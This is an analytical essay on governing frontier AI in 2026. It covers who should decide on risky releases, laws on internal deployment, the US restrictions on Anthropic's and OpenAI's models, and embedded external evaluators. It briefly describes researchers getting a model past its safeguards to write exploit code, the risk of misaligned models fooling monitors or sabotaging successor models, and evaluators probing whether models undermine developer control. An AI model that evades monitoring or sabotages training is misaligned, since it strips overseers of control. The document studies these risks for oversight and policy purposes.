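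Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, but she opposes slowing the research itself. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, but her argument does not depend on it. People trust a cryptographic method because many experts have tried to break it and failed. Nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few companies. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that others could too.

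The question became urgent because the NSA had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays this account from The New York Times. The NSA has since disputed such reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

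Goldwasser's case is strongest for research that looks for unknown weaknesses, since defenders will not replace a method they wrongly believe is safe. It is weaker for turning a known weakness into a practical attack that needs few resources. Defenders can usually start replacing a method once they know that it is failing and roughly how fast, while a thief would find the finished attack very useful. A company could therefore keep looking for unknown weaknesses but not build practical attacks, unless it needs one to find out how quickly people must replace the method.

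Anthropic and OpenAI are also strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Those safeguards may block academic cryptographers as well as criminals. If the companies want independent experts to keep testing this cryptography, they will have to give some of those experts trusted access too.

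## Who decides, and who has to be told

AI companies mostly decide for themselves whether to train a dangerous model, how to test it and who may use it first. These decisions affect how much risk everyone else faces, although the public never chose the companies for this role and cannot vote them out.

A company may own its model, but ownership does not normally include a right to endanger other people, which is why the owner of a chemical plant needs a permit to run it. The company also usually understands the model better than anyone else. That is a good reason to ask for its advice, but a surgeon also knows more than the patient and still needs the patient's agreement to operate.

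A better defence is that somebody has to decide and no public body has fully taken on the job. A company that decides has temporary authority, like a passer-by who takes charge at an accident until the ambulance arrives. The company should tell others what it is doing, let them check its claims, and hand over the decision once someone better placed can make it. Steel's argument about medical research implies that obeying the law could give the company a firmer right to decide, but only where lawmakers have considered the question.

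A company needs much less authority to withhold a model than to release it. Withholding a useful model deprives people of its benefits, but it doesn't expose them to a new danger.

### Who else could decide

| Decider | Knowledge | Incentives | Accountability | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | It sees the training, the tests and how staff use the model | It gains from selling the model and staying ahead of rivals | To investors, customers and courts, mostly after harm has happened | It can halt a run within minutes if its systems work |
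| Independent assessors | They know what the company lets them see | They need the company's permission to continue, and sometimes its money | To their funders and their professional reputation | Weeks or months |
| A national government | It has intelligence about attackers but depends on companies for facts about models | It answers to voters, but may favour its allies or want the model for itself | To courts, legislators and voters, if it acts openly | Days for an emergency order, often years for a law |
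| An international agreement | It needs inspections, which countries may refuse | Each country gains if the others hold back and it does not | To governments, including those of countries with no AI companies | Usually years |

An outside check is most useful when it relies on separate evidence. Suppose a company wrongly approves one dangerous release in ten, and a government reviewer running its own tests would catch 80% of these mistakes. Only 2% of dangerous releases would then go ahead. If the reviewer sees only the company's own results, it will probably miss whatever the company missed, and the figure will stay close to 10%. Adding a reviewer also blocks more safe releases. If the company and the reviewer each independently reject 10% of safe releases, together they will block 19%.

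A company should be able to halt a training run immediately without asking anyone. Starting a run, or resuming one after an accident, is less urgent and can usually wait until outsiders have examined the evidence.

A national government can't consent on behalf of people in other countries. An international agreement could give those people a say, and could also restrain rival companies. But it would be hard to enforce, because a data centre may look much the same from outside whether it is training a forbidden model or serving ordinary customers.

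### Where the law draws the line

Kwon and Casper argue that AI law has inherited assumptions from the regulation of ordinary products. It treats development and deployment as separate periods and outside users as the likely source of harm, and it imposes most duties when a product reaches the market.

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company places a system on the market or puts it into service. A company can put a system into service by using it internally, so the Act probably covers some internal deployment. However, it exempts systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research and development. A model that a company uses both to run scientific experiments and to maintain its software might or might not be exempt.

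The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models applies before a model is released. Developers that follow it need a general safety and security framework and must report serious incidents throughout a model's life. But they don't have to submit the detailed report on a model until they place it on the market. That report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop or evaluate other models, so regulators may learn the details of risky internal use only after it has happened.

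Laws in two American states address internal use directly. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, has similar provisions. The table gives Kwon and Casper's reading of these laws and of a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, as they stood in January 2026.

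| Law or proposal | Does it cover internal use? | How officials find out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Probably, once the system is in service | Safety framework, incident reports, and a model report at release | The company judges which changes are large enough to require a new assessment |
| SB 53 (California) | Yes | Quarterly summaries, incident reports within 15 days, and protected whistleblowers | Key terms such as "extensively" have no definition, and nobody independent verifies the summaries |
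| RAISE Act (New York) | Yes | Quarterly summaries, incident reports within 72 hours, and a register of developers | The same gaps as in California, with no protection for whistleblowers and a scope limited to New York |
| Federal proposal | Officials can enforce it only after external release | Officials can demand code, data and weights | They must already know which company to investigate |

Quarterly summaries suit a product that changes a few times a year, but a company that retrains an internal model every two weeks will change it about six times between summaries. Neither state law defines which of those changes require a new disclosure. Incident reports are faster, but they go to officials and not necessarily to the victim. A report to California two weeks after the July intrusion would not have helped Hugging Face stop the attack.

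Kwon and Casper also identify a circular problem. Regulators need information about internal models to know what to investigate, but often need to investigate to get that information. Employees can supply it without an investigation because they see what customers and journalists cannot. New York's lack of whistleblower protection is therefore a serious omission, even though its deadline for incident reports is much shorter than California's.

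### What companies should disclose about internal models

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) say in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies in detail what companies should reveal about internal use. They propose rules for any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as writing training code, generating training data or evaluating other models, even if customers can also use it. This scope fits the danger better than one limited to unreleased models, because a public model can also sabotage its successor if the company gives it the opportunity.

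The proposal covers four subjects:

- Capabilities: how far internal models surpass public ones, for example at hacking, and what share of the company's internal computing for running models they use.
- Usage: which tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- Safeguards: how the company monitors the models, and whether it has tested if they can fool the monitors.
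- Governance: who has access, which uses the company forbids, and how it responds to worrying behaviour.

Publishing some of these answers could do harm. Details of the monitoring might help an attacker or a misaligned model evade it. News that a company had moved much of its computing power to internal research might lead rivals to do the same. Charnock and colleagues would therefore publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders, under confidentiality agreements if necessary. A company could also reveal some facts to regulators first and to the public after a short delay. To keep the information current without constant testing, it could report benchmark scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came first.

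This is a sensible compromise, but written answers can't reveal flaws that the company doesn't know about. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Outsiders therefore need some opportunity to test the safeguards themselves.

Regulators need enough technical detail to challenge the company's argument, likely victims need a warning in time to act, and voters need to know that a model exists and roughly what it can do. A company can tell voters this much while keeping the details of its safeguards secret.

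### The US restrictions of June 2026

The US government was testing some companies' models before it began restricting them. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the government signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. On 2 June President Trump ordered federal agencies to set up a voluntary system for companies to give the government up to 30 days' early access to powerful models. Officials intervened in two releases that month, before the system existed.

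| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Action | On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals | In late June it asked OpenAI to begin with a small group of approved partners |
| Reason | Concern about a way round Fable's safeguards | Hacking abilities similar to those of Mythos |
| Immediate effect | Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers | OpenAI opened a limited preview on 26 June |
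| Outcome | Some US organisations regained Mythos on 26 June; the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July | OpenAI was updating the model for ChatGPT by August |

Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June. The order three days later covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it shut off the models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known US use of export-control powers of this kind. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official's confirmation that the Commerce Department sent the order.

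Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It later learned more about the evidence, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tested other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same code, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

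If those tests are right, withdrawing Fable reduced the danger very little, because attackers could have used another model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, and officials could not know on the first day whether the same trick would unlock more dangerous abilities. A brief suspension to find out would have been defensible. But the order gave Anthropic too little information to answer the concern quickly, and it sorted users by nationality, which is a poor guide to who will misuse a model. It also took Mythos away from partners who were using it for defence.

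Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* quotes Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, as saying that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Early testing was supposed to be voluntary, so the word "approve" suggests that it was turning into something closer to a licence.

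Two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 while the administration worked on its system for testing new models, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI shared the names of proposed customers, and that officials gave feedback.

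Sam Altman told his staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to a memo reported by The Information and cited by Axios. He wanted a more sustainable arrangement for later releases. OpenAI said that its participation was voluntary and that it accepted the restriction because it thought this was the best way to reach more customers within weeks. However, it agreed two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic to take its best models offline, so it had good reason to expect trouble if it refused.

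### The case for and against a government gate

A government has a better claim than a company to decide which risks citizens should bear, because citizens can vote it out. It can also apply one rule to every company in the country, so a careful developer does not lose customers to a careless one. Its intelligence agencies may know that a foreign power is trying to steal a model or that criminals are planning to use it. Anthropic believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

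Critics doubt that the arrangements of June 2026 met that description. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called them an informal licensing system without consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab described a "backdoor licensing regime" built from older legal powers. Without published criteria or an appeal, officials can favour a company or a customer for political reasons, and the loser cannot prove it. The June process made this possible, whether or not officials did so.

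The government may also acquire a financial interest in the releases it is supposed to judge. The Center for AI Safety cites reports that OpenAI was considering giving the United States a 5% stake in the company, under a proposal for other leading developers to do the same.

The next version of the process remained secret. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in August the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting models and would share the details only with selected companies. Smaller AI companies were unhappy about this, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). Officials have reason to hide specific test questions, since a developer could train a model to pass them. But hiding the criteria, deadlines and grounds for refusal would mainly protect officials from criticism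 and give an advantage to the large companies that have seen them.

Checks at release also come too late to prevent some of the worst dangers. In late June, officials were checking which customers could use GPT-5.6 Sol. This could not have prevented the intrusion into Hugging Face the following month, because it happened during an internal test. The order against Anthropic did apply inside the company, but it only excluded foreign employees and did not address what the models could do while Americans used them.

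These failures are a reason to improve government control, but they do not make a company a better judge in its own case. Legislators could require public criteria, written reasons, a quick appeal and equal treatment of competitors. They could also let officials examine the most capable models before companies use them widely in-house. These examinations would slow some useful work and require the government to hire many more people who understand AI, so they make sense only for models that could realistically cause very serious harm.

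### A voluntary accord

The administration chose self-regulation for the time being. On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The companies promised stronger internal controls, outside auditors and a committee of each board to review the auditors' reports. The accord left open whether to turn these promises into law later. Trump called it "morally binding", but *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) points out that its scope and enforcement were unclear.

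*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a first board review by the same date. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract, then release several more models before anybody learned what the auditor had found.

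### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

Some outsiders have already begun this kind of work. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues, as METR does, that tests just before release come too late. It adds that many risks depend on how the company manages the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every use, and that outsiders can check this only from inside the company.

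On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory that studies AI behaviour, has six weeks to study how well OpenAI's own alignment tests work. Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside models, will help monitor training runs, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's than an independent judge's.

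In September, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Talking to employees matters because they can tell an assessor which questions to ask. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

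The publication rules give the assessors some freedom. Apollo will publish two reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns in conversation with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

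Transluce controls the text of its report and accepts no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI provides computing power and workspace. OpenAI can request the removal of non-public information and decides whether to grant Transluce further access, but Transluce will publish which requests it made and which ones OpenAI refused. The most damaging restriction is that Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models the public knows least about. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, so people with authority over the company should see any worrying results, but the public will have to trust the committee to act on them.

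Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot because it is voluntary, but considers it a retreat from Altman's promise. That seems fair, since the pilot lets outsiders examine training and internal use, but OpenAI still chooses most of what they see and they have no power to stop anything. OpenAI released three models within three weeks in September, so a four-month assessment could easily end after the models it examined had been released or used to build new ones. Regulators could make such assessments more effective by requiring a company to respond to serious findings before it continues the work in question.

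### The proposal to ban superintelligence

A ban on development would take the decision away from the company. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. According to the Reason magazine article *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

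Such a law would address theft, escape and dangerous internal use, because the company would not have the forbidden model. It would also let elected representatives make the decision. There is some public support for slowing down. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter cites a Pew survey in which 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. But people can want slower progress without wanting a ban, and a survey cannot settle which models Congress should ban.

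Drawing that line is the bill's main difficulty. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so legislators have to identify earlier systems that might lead to one. A broad definition of the precursor traits may ban useful models that already exist, as Reason warns in its headline, while a narrow one may let a developer come very close to the forbidden system before the law applies. The developer might also not know which side of the line a model will fall on until after training it.

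In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. The ban would target an activity inside companies instead of a level of intelligence, but the boundary is still unclear. AI systems already write training code and generate training data, and a ban on all such help would stop much ordinary research. A workable version might limit how much of the process can run without human review. To enforce that limit, officials would need to know what share of the changes to a model's training a person had checked. Charnock and colleagues want companies to disclose this figure, among others.

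An American ban would also leave developers in other countries free to continue, including any that are less careful. A ban is therefore easier to defend if other countries with advanced AI industries adopt it too, and if each can verify that the others are complying.
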